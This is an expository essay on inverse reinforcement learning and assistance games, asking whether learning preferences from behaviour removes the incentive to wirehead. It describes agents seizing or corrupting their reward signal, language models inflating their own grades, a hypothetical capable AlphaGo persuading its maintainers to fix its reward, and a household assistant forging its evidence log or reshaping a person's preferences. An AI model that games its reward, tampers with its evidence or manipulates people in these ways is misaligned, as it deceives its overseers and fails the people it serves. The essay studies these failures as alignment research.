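# Wireheading and reward ambiguity in learning human preferences from behaviour

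## How a machine can learn what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. A program observes someone's choices, works out which goals would make those choices likely, and can then act on those goals. Part of its appeal is practical, which *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the subject, illustrates with a self-driving car. To write the car's goal by hand, an engineer would have to list everything a good driver cares about and then weigh each item against the others, deciding for example how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. It is easier to record people driving and infer the weights from the recordings.

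Learning from behaviour also seems safer than the usual alternative, which is to send the machine a stream of scores and build it to make them as high as possible. A machine that can tamper with the scores may raise them without doing the work, which is known as wireheading. Learning from behaviour appears to avoid this problem because it needs no stream of scores.

### States, actions and reward

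Both approaches use a mathematical model called a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state $s$, an agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action given the state. A reward function $R$ gives each state (in some versions, each pair of state and action) a number for how good it is.

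An agent that grabbed the highest reward available at the next step would often do badly, so the quantity to maximise is the expected total over time:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots \mid \pi\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the total discounted reward an agent can expect under reward function $R$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a policy with the highest expected total.

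All this assumes that the rewards are the right ones. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) question that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended reward, which would lead to the task getting done, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. That number might come from a sensor, a program that scores the agent's performance, or a supervisor with a button. Here, "reward function" means the rule that assigns rewards, and "reward signal" means the number that physically arrives.

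A formula for the gap between them comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Write $\dot{R}(s)$ for the true reward in state $s$ and $\hat{R}(s)$ for the observed one. Then

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

where $C_s$ is whatever the channel does to the number in that state. In most states, one hopes, it does nothing. Their example of a state where it does something is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that the sensor reports the maximum. The true reward of a robot in a shower is presumably close to zero. Random noise in the signal would average out over many visits, but this error is the same every time, and a robot that maximises observed reward has every reason to stay under the water.

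An agent can earn a high score without doing the intended task even when the reward channel is intact. The same paper describes a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. Nothing had interfered with the score counter, but the points were a poor measure of racing. Wireheading is the narrower case in which the agent gains control of the signal, or of the evidence behind it, so that the signal stops tracking what it was meant to measure.

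### The rats and the reward sensor

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction, where Larry Niven used it in 1969 to describe addiction to electric current fed directly into the brain. James Olds, then a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, had discovered the phenomenon itself partly by accident. He meant to implant an electrode in a region of a rat's brain involved in controlling sleep, but missed. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a biographical memoir, describes how Olds was checking the equipment when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock.

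*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports the experiment that followed. A rat in a box could press a lever to send a brief pulse of current into its own brain. According to a later summary, NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the current was available for three hours and then switched off for half an hour, so the difference in pressing showed whether the stimulation itself kept the rat pressing. It clearly did at some sites, especially in the septal area.

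Thompson quotes Olds's account of a test in which a rat that had gone 24 hours without food entered a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the stimulus halfway down the right arm. It learned to run to that point, stopped there, and never reached the food. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that once rats were used to the box, they pressed a pedal that delivered no stimulus about five times an hour or less. With an electrode in the best location, the rate could reach 7,000 presses an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

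Retellings have exaggerated the story a little. Everitt and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, describe the rats as "even forgetting to eat and sleep", but the 26-hour rat did sleep. With electrodes further forward in the brain, Olds found something like satiation. A rat that pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times when it had all 24. The extreme version is therefore true of only some sites in the brain. The comparison with machines depends only on the milder point that a direct route to the reward can displace the things the reward normally accompanies, such as food.

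In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares a reinforcement learner whose action raises its observed reward to a rat that pushes a bar to send current to the reward centre of its brain. As the machine's equivalent of the bar, Hibbard cites the "delusion box" that Ring and Orseau imagine in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), which gives an agent direct control over its own inputs. Ring and Orseau show that reinforcement-learning agents would use it.

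*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) shows in a few lines of algebra why an agent would seize its reward signal rather than work. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that some action always sets the signal to 1, that it is available in every state, and that honest work yields an expected signal of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. Seizing the signal at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and no policy can do better. An agent that does one step of honest work first, and then whatever is best, gets at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is lower by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, the agent that seizes the signal gets 10 and the one that works first gets at most 9.8. The argument depends heavily on its premises, since the manipulating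 action has to carry no penalty, always be available and always work. If those premises hold, the conclusion is hard to avoid, however good the agent is at its job.

Africa and Ting also tried it on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model did a task, graded its own answer, and in one condition received that grade as its reward. On summarisation, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. Quality reached about 0.20 when an outside grader supplied the reward. A third condition, in which the model graded itself but the grade did not affect its reward, weakens the result. The model's grades for its summaries were still about 0.55 above their measured quality, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the rest came from the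 model's control over its reward.

The algebra describes the best policy for an agent in that position, but a trained system may not learn it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents were rewarded for finishing and for relieving three simulated "needs" that build up over time, as hunger does. Relief could earn them at most 0.75 per episode. Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset the needs to zero. On every layout checked, finishing the task earned more than an agent could get without finishing, and the best policy was to press the reset once or twice and still reach the goal. Yet agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 for agents without it. The behaviour of the agents with the reset stayed close to random, so the easy reward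 seems to have stalled their learning rather than led them to seize the signal deliberately. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, agents learned the task in every run. Wireheading can evidently happen even when it isn't the best policy. Learning from behaviour, though, is mainly meant to help with the other case, where an agent would wirehead because it would earn more reward that way.

### Working backwards from behaviour

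Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual problem by inferring an unknown reward function from known behaviour. The machine should not simply adopt the reward function it infers as its own. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot watching someone in the morning will infer a desire for coffee, but it should want the person to have coffee rather than want coffee itself. They formalise this idea as the assistance game, in which human and machine share one reward function that only the human knows.

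Behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every policy equally good and so fits anything a person might do. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2007, therefore keep a whole probability distribution over reward functions and update it by Bayes' theorem as actions come in. If $D$ is the list of observed states and actions, then

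$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a reward function after seeing the behaviour. The right side multiplies the prior, its probability before seeing the behaviour, by the probability of each observed action if that reward function were the true one. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and dividing the right side by its total over all candidate reward functions makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the action probabilities assumes that the choices are independent given the reward function, which is reasonable if the person's way of choosing stays the same throughout.

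The last factor needs a human model: an assumption about how likely each action is, given what the person wants. To assume that people always take the best action would be too strict, because one slip would then rule out the true reward function for good. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

Better actions are exponentially more likely, but worse ones still happen. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\alpha = 0$, every action is equally likely, so behaviour carries no information about what the person wants. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of a mistake approaches zero. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several experiments in which this formula predicted human actions well, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement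 Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model. The formula is plausible, but it is probably popular partly because it is convenient.

### The household assistant

The example used from here on is a household assistant meant to help a person who lives alone. A camera in the kitchen films the person. Software recognises what the person is doing in the video and writes each action into a log, with entries such as "made coffee" and "opened the window". The assistant learns from the log. It has no score to maximise and no button for the person to press, and it starts out uncertain about what the person likes.

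Suppose the assistant considers only two reward functions. Under $R_C$ the person prefers coffee, so making coffee is worth 2 and making tea is worth 1. Under $R_T$ the values are reversed. Each morning is a single choice with no later consequences, so the value of an action is its reward. The assistant starts by assigning each reward function a probability of 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 1.

On the first morning the log reads "made coffee". If $R_C$ is true, the probability of that action is

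$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{1}} \approx 0.73$$

and if $R_T$ is true it is $e^1/(e^1+e^2) \approx 0.27$. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(R_C \mid \text{coffee}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.73$$

A second coffee raises this probability to 0.88 and a third raises it to 0.95. If the second entry had been "made tea" instead, the probability would have returned to 0.5. The result also depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, which describes a more reliable person, the first coffee alone would have raised the probability to 0.88.

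Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner in this position minimises its expected loss by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and choosing the best action under that average. After one logged coffee, assuming a drink is worth the same whoever makes it, coffee scores $0.73 \times 2 + 0.27 \times 1 = 1.73$ and tea scores 1.27, so the assistant should switch on the coffee machine tomorrow.

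The reward that counts in this procedure is the person's, and it depends on what the person actually gets to drink. The assistant receives no reward signal that it could increase, as the rat could by pressing its lever. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes machines that would be provably beneficial to people, and treats human behaviour as "the ultimate source of information about human preferences". The assistant, however, never observes the person's behaviour directly. It has log entries that software wrote from camera video, and all of that equipment is in the same house as the assistant. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the wireheading problem as agents "subverting evidence or reward", and an assistant without a reward signal still has evidence. Does learning from behaviour remove the reason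 to wirehead, or could the assistant have a reason to tamper with the evidence instead?

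## What assistance games assume and why they are said to prevent wireheading

Russell (2019) argues in *Human Compatible* that a machine that learns what a person wants by playing an assistance game with them has no reason to wirehead, because tampering with its evidence would only leave it knowing less. The argument is correct if the assistant understands how its evidence arises. Whether it applies to a real household assistant depends on what the game assumes.

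### The game, part by part

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a list of parts:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The states $S$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ are the same as in the Markov decision process. $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the human and to the assistant (the R stands for "robot"), and the transition probability $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ depends on both players' actions.

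The new part is $\Theta$, a set of possible reward parameters. Each $\theta$ defines one reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. For the household assistant, $\Theta$ has two members, one for a person who prefers coffee and one for a person who prefers tea. The distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and $\theta$.

The game begins with a starting state and a $\theta$ drawn at random from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their own actions, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward.

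The assistant "receives" the reward in the sense that it counts towards the assistant's total, but the assistant does not observe it. If it did, it would soon work out $\theta$. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) make this clear when they restate the game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The assistant can observe only the state of the world and the human's last action, so the game contains no reward signal for it to seize.

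A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. The best pair has the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over $P_0$.

### Turning two players into one

Problems in which players share a goal but hold different information are hard to solve because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen. The running time of general algorithms for these problems grows doubly exponentially. The assistance game is easier because it has only one private fact, $\theta$, which never changes.

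Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploit this by imagining a coordinator who sees whatever both players can see and tells each of them what to do. The coordinator doesn't know $\theta$ either, so it gives the human a rule, such as "make coffee if you prefer coffee and tea if you prefer tea", rather than a specific action. It tells the assistant which action to take. When the human applies the rule, the coordinator sees the resulting action and updates its probabilities for $\theta$ by Bayes' theorem.

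That leaves one decision-maker in a partly hidden world, a problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so a kitchen with 10 states and 2 possible preferences gives 20 hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. The assistant can therefore play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$.

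The coordinator still has a great many options. With one human action to fill in for every possible $\theta$, the number is

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$$

With two drinks, two preferences and two assistant actions, the coordinator has $2^2 \times 2 = 8$ options at each step. With five actions for each player and ten possible preferences, it has about 49 million. Malik and colleagues reduce the second figure to five, the number of assistant actions. While planning, the coordinator knows how the assistant would respond to each human action, so it can calculate what a human with a given $\theta$ would do instead of searching through all the rules. They prove that the resulting plan is still optimal, and in their tests the change sped up exact methods by several orders of magnitude.

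### Why the human teaches and the assistant asks

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the human acts as if nobody were watching, which is usually a mistake in an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why with an example. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

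Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. A human who ignored the assistant would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. An assistant that took this at face value would conclude that $\theta$ was somewhere below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the assistant concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In general, making one of each beats making two staples when

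$$1 + 50 > 2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta)$$

which means when $\theta$ is above $41/92$, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it beats making two paperclips when $\theta$ is below $51/92$, or about 0.55. A human acting alone would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. Nobody has told the human to teach. Teaching pays because the assistant's later work counts towards the same total.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in simulation. An assistant inferred the rewards in a grid from a simulated human's route, then had to navigate the grid itself. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the assistant had lower regret (it lost less true reward relative to the best policy) when the human chose a route to teach it than when the human just collected reward. In their illustrated example, the reward-collecting human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the assistant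 learned little beyond where that spot was.

No real people took part in the experiment, so it shows what a person ought to do, not what people actually do. Some informal evidence of actual behaviour comes from Hadfield-Menell's interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. He mentions people who avoid clicking on things they would like to see because they don't want a recommendation system to show them more of the same.

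*Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), a set of conference slides, lists an incentive for the assistant to ask questions first among the properties of optimal play. Suppose that, for the household assistant, serving the drink the person wants is worth 1 and serving the other is worth 0. If both preferences are equally likely, serving a drink straight away is worth 0.5 on average. Asking first is worth $1 - c$, where $c$ is the value lost by bothering the person, so the assistant should ask whenever $c$ is below 0.5. After three logged coffees, when its probability for coffee has reached 0.95, it should ask only if $c$ is below 0.05.

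Russell explains in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that uncertainty about the reward function changes what a machine does only when the machine can still learn more about that function. Otherwise, it can act on the average of the possible reward functions. The same reasoning underlies the off-switch game, a related model in which an uncertain assistant has a reason to let a person switch it off.

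### What has to be true for this to work

One assumption is that the human has a single fixed reward function and knows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this explicitly by making $\theta$ static and having the human observe it. The human may still be unable to state the reward function. Russell compares this kind of knowledge to the way people know the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the rule.

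The assumption is still awkward, as Hadfield-Menell grants in the interview with Filan. If $\theta$ stands for what someone feels like having today, it isn't fixed. If it stands for something deeper, such as what would be good for the person overall, it may be fixed, but the person probably doesn't know it. Lawrence Chan, with Hadfield-Menell, Srinivasa and Dragan (2019), drops the requirement that the human knows the reward from the start. In their model, the assistive multi-armed bandit, the human has to try options to discover which are good, and the assistant sees which options the human tries but not how they turn out. If someone who had never tasted coffee ordered one and disliked it, an assistant that took the order as a settled preference would keep bringing more.

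The true $\theta$ also has to be among the candidates that the assistant considers. The definition guarantees this, because $\theta$ is drawn from the same distribution $P_0$ that the assistant starts with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not discuss what happens otherwise. A prior that is merely lopsided does little lasting harm. If the household assistant had started with a probability of 0.01 that the person prefers coffee, five mornings of coffee would have raised it to 0.6. If it had started with 0, the probability would have stayed at 0 after any number of mornings, because Bayes' theorem updates a probability by multiplying it.

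In real systems, the problem is usually something that nobody thought to represent. Hadfield-Menell's example is Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it afterwards. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, shows in a simple model that an assistant with this kind of gap can keep making mistakes indefinitely. According to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed *Human Compatible*, Russell's reply is that the assistant should never give any hypothesis zero probability, and should bring in more complicated hypotheses when the simple ones explain the data badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but might take too much computation.

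To get from actions to $\theta$, the assistant needs a correct human model. In the original game, an optimal human faces an assistant that knows exactly how an optimal human behaves. Malik and colleagues relax this. They let the human choose actions with probability

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma))$$

where $Q_H$ is the total reward the human can expect from taking action $a^H$ if the assistant then follows its plan $\sigma$ (the state $s$ here includes $\theta$). Boltzmann rationality has this form, so the human can now make mistakes. The human still takes the assistant's future responses into account, so teaching survives as well. But Malik and colleagues state a condition: the designer has to know the distribution of the human's actions. They have in effect replaced a perfectly rational human with one whose irrationality the assistant understands perfectly. That is a real improvement,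 though perhaps a smaller one than "relaxing rationality" suggests.

Both players must also know what game they are in and agree on how to play it. Shared knowledge of $P_0$ is part of the game's definition, but agreement is a stronger assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a single-player problem by assuming that someone can program both players to follow a common plan, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

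However, an efficient way of communicating preferences can be quite arbitrary. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell describes a person who walks around a maze while an assistant watches. If the person doesn't care about this particular maze, they can use their moves as a binary code, with left for 0 and right for 1, to convey any amount of detail about what they want. If the assistant decodes it wrongly, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be. A person who makes tea to mean "coffee, please" gets the wrong drink every morning unless the assistant knows the code. Plain demonstrations carry less information, but they mostly still work when the assistant misunderstands how the person is communicating.

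More recently, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first provably efficient algorithms for learning to play such games through repetition, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They measure success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight. With these algorithms, the players don't need to agree beforehand, but the assistant still has to see the human's actions.

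The theorems also assume an assistant that infers and plans without error. The original paper leaves this implicit, apart from a warning that the single-player problem may still be very hard to solve. Russell's slides make it explicit by proposing to assume that the robot solves its formal problem "arbitrarily well". Actual programs have to approximate, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents one that does so in the building game Minecraft. The program extends AlphaZero, which plans by searching through possible moves, with a neural network that predicts the human's actions and the rewards. In a study with real participants, it significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. An approximate assistant can therefore be useful, at least in a world where the software keeps an exact record of who did what.

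A kitchen keeps no such record, and this is probably the assumption that matters most for wireheading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the players observe each other's actions, but they leave implicit the earlier step of determining which events in the world count as the human's actions. The set $A^H$ is given as part of the game. In the household, the recognition software determines which events count, and nothing in the original definition corresponds to the software, the camera or the log.

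Later definitions make room for them. Shah and colleagues, in a 2020 paper that treats assistance as a general problem, allow the players to see the world only in part. They did not study what follows from this, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out before taking up the question themselves. Their version gives each player a set of possible observations and adds a rule,

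$$O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$$

for the probability that the human observes $o^H$ and the assistant observes $o^A$, given the new state and both players' actions. (They write A for the assistant, where the earlier papers have R.) A log entry can now be part of $o^A$. And because the assistant's own action $a^A$ appears in the rule, the assistant can affect what the log contains, just as it can affect what the human sees. The added realism has a price. The players may now hold private information about much more than $\theta$, so the shortcut to a small single-player problem no longer works in general, and finding the best pair of policies becomes as hard as it was for shared-goal problems at large.

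### Why seizing the signal would only lose information

Russell introduces the argument with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo receives a reward of +1 for winning a game, and because it models only the board, it cannot represent any other way to earn that reward. A far more capable version might learn that it runs on a computer and that the people who maintain the computer could be persuaded to set the reward signal to +1 permanently. If it were designed to maximise the signal, it would persuade them to do so.

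Russell thinks the mistake is to treat the signal as the reward. In an assistance game, the reward is how well things go for the person, and a signal "reports on (rather than constitutes)" it. An assistant that takes over the signal therefore gains no reward and stops finding out how well it is doing. In the earlier article, Russell describes a human who gives a machine a score as performing "an action that selects a number". On this view, a score is evidence about what the person wants, much as the person making coffee is, so the argument applies to the household assistant's log as well as to a reward signal.

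It is easy to check with numbers. Suppose that the person has one of two wishes, A or B, each with probability 0.5, and that serving the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the log is honest and the person never slips, the log reveals the wish and the assistant earns 1. Now suppose that the assistant forces the log to say "A" whatever the person does. The entry then appears with probability 1 under either wish, and Bayes' theorem gives

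$$P(A \mid \text{log says "A"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5$$

After forcing the log, the assistant has no more information than it did at the start, so it earns 0.5 on average whatever it serves, half of the 1 it could have earned with an honest log. A reinforcement learner that earned 1 each time the log said "A" would instead average 0.5 with an honest log and 1 with a forced one.

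The conclusion doesn't depend on a person who never slips. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with $\alpha = 1$, an honest entry is right with probability 0.73, so following it earns 0.73, which is still better than 0.5. Behind both cases lies a standard result about decisions by a single agent, that free information never lowers the reward it can expect:

$$\sum_o P(o)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, o] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$$

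On the left, the assistant sees an observation $o$ and then picks its best action. On the right, it picks without looking.

The inequality is "at least" rather than "more than", which weakens the argument a little, because the two sides are equal whenever no possible observation would change the assistant's choice. If the household assistant has logged three coffees, a fourth entry reading "made tea" would lower its probability for coffee only to 0.88, and it would still serve coffee. Faking that one entry would therefore not reduce the expected value of its choice the next morning, although faking every later entry might. Russell's claim that a rational learner has an incentive to avoid any kind of wireheading strictly holds only while the assistant has something useful left to learn. After that, the assistant is indifferent to wireheading.

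An assistant could also change the person's preferences instead of tampering with the log, for instance by talking a tea drinker into wanting coffee because coffee is easier to make. Russell argues in the earlier article that the assistant has to maximise the person's original reward function, so serving coffee would still be judged by the person's original preference for tea. This prevents the manipulation only if the person has one original reward function, so it depends on the assumption of a fixed $\theta$, which already has some problems.

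The calculation about the log assumes that the assistant knows a forced log is uninformative. This issue doesn't arise in the original game, which has no log. The assistant sees the human's action directly, and none of its own actions can change what it sees. The original game therefore provides no evidence that an assistant would leave its log alone.

In the version that Emmons and colleagues study, the rule $O$ can express the difference between an honest entry and a forced one, and an assistant with the correct rule would reason as above. An assistant whose rule wrongly treated every entry as honest would become certain of A after reading the forced "A". It would expect to earn 1 but would actually earn 0.5. The loss would be as large as before, but the assistant's own estimates would not show it. The assistant must also treat the log as evidence of what the person wants, rather than treat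 a log full of "A"s as the goal.

Shah holds that assistance games describe what we want from a machine, but not how to build it. An assistant with the right candidate reward functions and the right account of how its observations arise would behave well, but nobody knows how to write either of them down. Hadfield-Menell similarly calls assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool in the interview with Filan. Hadfield-Menell thinks that designing a present-day system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe on its own, because inference methods at the time of the interview could not keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty.

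The model that connects behaviour to preferences may not have to be perfect. In the review, Rohin Shah suggests that an assistant unsure of the reward would let people switch it off, so they could perhaps correct its mistakes as they came up. Shah does not find it obvious that this would be enough.

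## Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 and acknowledged that behaviour does not determine the reward function. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Ng and Russell also worked out which other rewards fit the behaviour when a person always acts optimally and the reward depends only on the state. Later work has refined their answer, but the ambiguity remains. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still calls the task "inherently ill-posed".

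A designer can easily exclude the zero reward, but many other reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of them would lead an assistant to act quite differently.

### What unlimited data leaves open

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. They called it potential shaping. In the version given by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the new reward is

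$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the person has moved from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\Phi$ gives each state any number at all. (Both rewards may depend on $s$, on $s'$ and on the action taken.) Over time, the added terms cancel almost completely:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Whatever the person does, their total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where they started. Every policy therefore keeps its rank.

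Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 when the kettle is hot and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Heating the kettle adds 4.5 to the reward. Emptying it one step later subtracts 5, which is 4.5 when discounted back to the start, so the two changes cancel. We therefore cannot tell from a log of someone making tea whether they enjoy having a hot kettle and dislike emptying it, or care only about the tea.

Skalse and colleagues add a second kind of change, $S'$-redistribution, for actions whose results depend on chance. It moves reward between an action's possible results while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose a toaster has a 90% chance of browning a slice and a 10% chance of burning it. Someone who values good toast at 1 and burnt toast at 0 expects 0.9 from each slice. So does someone who values good toast at 0 and burnt toast at 9, and they would use the toaster exactly as often.

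How much remains open depends on the data. The choices of a person who always acts optimally reveal only which actions are best, so every reward function with the same best actions fits them. A Boltzmann-rational person gives away more by making mistakes. For a single choice between two drinks,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{coffee})}{P(\text{tea})} = \alpha\left[R(\text{coffee}) - R(\text{tea})\right]$$

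If $\alpha$ is 1 and the person makes coffee on 73% of mornings, coffee must be worth 1 more than tea. If they made it every morning, a learner that assumed they were optimal could infer only that coffee was worth more. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited observation of a Boltzmann-rational person determines the reward except for the two changes above and the rewards of events that the person can never reach.

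A learner can also ask people to compare two short stretches of behaviour. If the answers contain Boltzmann noise, and the learner can repeat every possible comparison many times, it can determine every reward except those of impossible events. Perfectly consistent answers are less informative because they show the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. All this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

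Outside knowledge can resolve the remaining ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result from van der Laan and colleagues that behaviour identifies the reward exactly if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. In the drinks example, behaviour gives the difference between the rewards for coffee and tea, and knowing that going without a drink is worth 0 fixes both values. But somebody has to know that already, because it can't be learned from the log.

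### When the ambiguity does harm

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the assistant uses the inferred reward only to find the best policy in the environment where it watched the person, because reward functions that differ only by shaping or redistribution lead to the same policy. The ambiguity left by consistent comparisons is an exception. Knowing that someone ranks coffee above tea and tea above water does not tell us whether they would rather have tea for certain or an even chance of coffee or water.

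This ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. With a better toaster that burns one slice in a hundred, the person who likes good toast expects a reward of 0.99 from each slice, and the person who likes burnt toast expects 0.09. An assistant that had settled on the burnt-toast reward function would look for a toaster that burnt every slice. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any expected reward for that action.

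An assistant is nearly always in this position, because it can do things that the person could not do or never did, such as buying a different toaster. A reward function that rewards the log entry "made coffee" instead of the coffee also fits behaviour in an ordinary kitchen perfectly. It does no harm until something can write the entry without making the coffee.

Watching the same person in several environments helps narrow down which rewards fit their behaviour. Suppose that making toast takes effort equal to 0.6 units of reward, and that the toaster deteriorates until it burns half the slices. Someone who likes good toast now expects a reward of 0.5 and stops making it, while someone who likes burnt toast expects 4.5 and continues. If people act optimally, observing them across a wide enough range of environments removes this kind of ambiguity. The method works because the learner already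 has a correct model of how the person's preferences lead to actions.

### Separating what people want from how they plan

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. What the learner observes is the policy

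$$\pi = p(R)$$

and its task is to split $\pi$ back into $p$ and $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann let the learner know $\pi$ perfectly, so a shortage of data cannot be to blame for anything that goes wrong.

Take a person who makes coffee every morning. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Coffee is worth | Tea is worth | The person makes | The assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 2 | 1 | coffee | coffee |
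| Picks the worst option | −2 | −1 | coffee | tea |
| Makes coffee from habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | coffee | either |

Observing the person on more mornings or in other environments cannot separate these pairs, because reversing both the planner and the reward always gives the original actions, and a habit can cover every situation. Mistakes don't separate them either. In the Boltzmann formula, changing the sign of $\alpha$ and of every value leaves their product unchanged, so both versions of the person make coffee on 73% of mornings. Researchers normally avoid this problem by taking $\alpha$ to be positive, which is an assumption about people that no behaviour could confirm.

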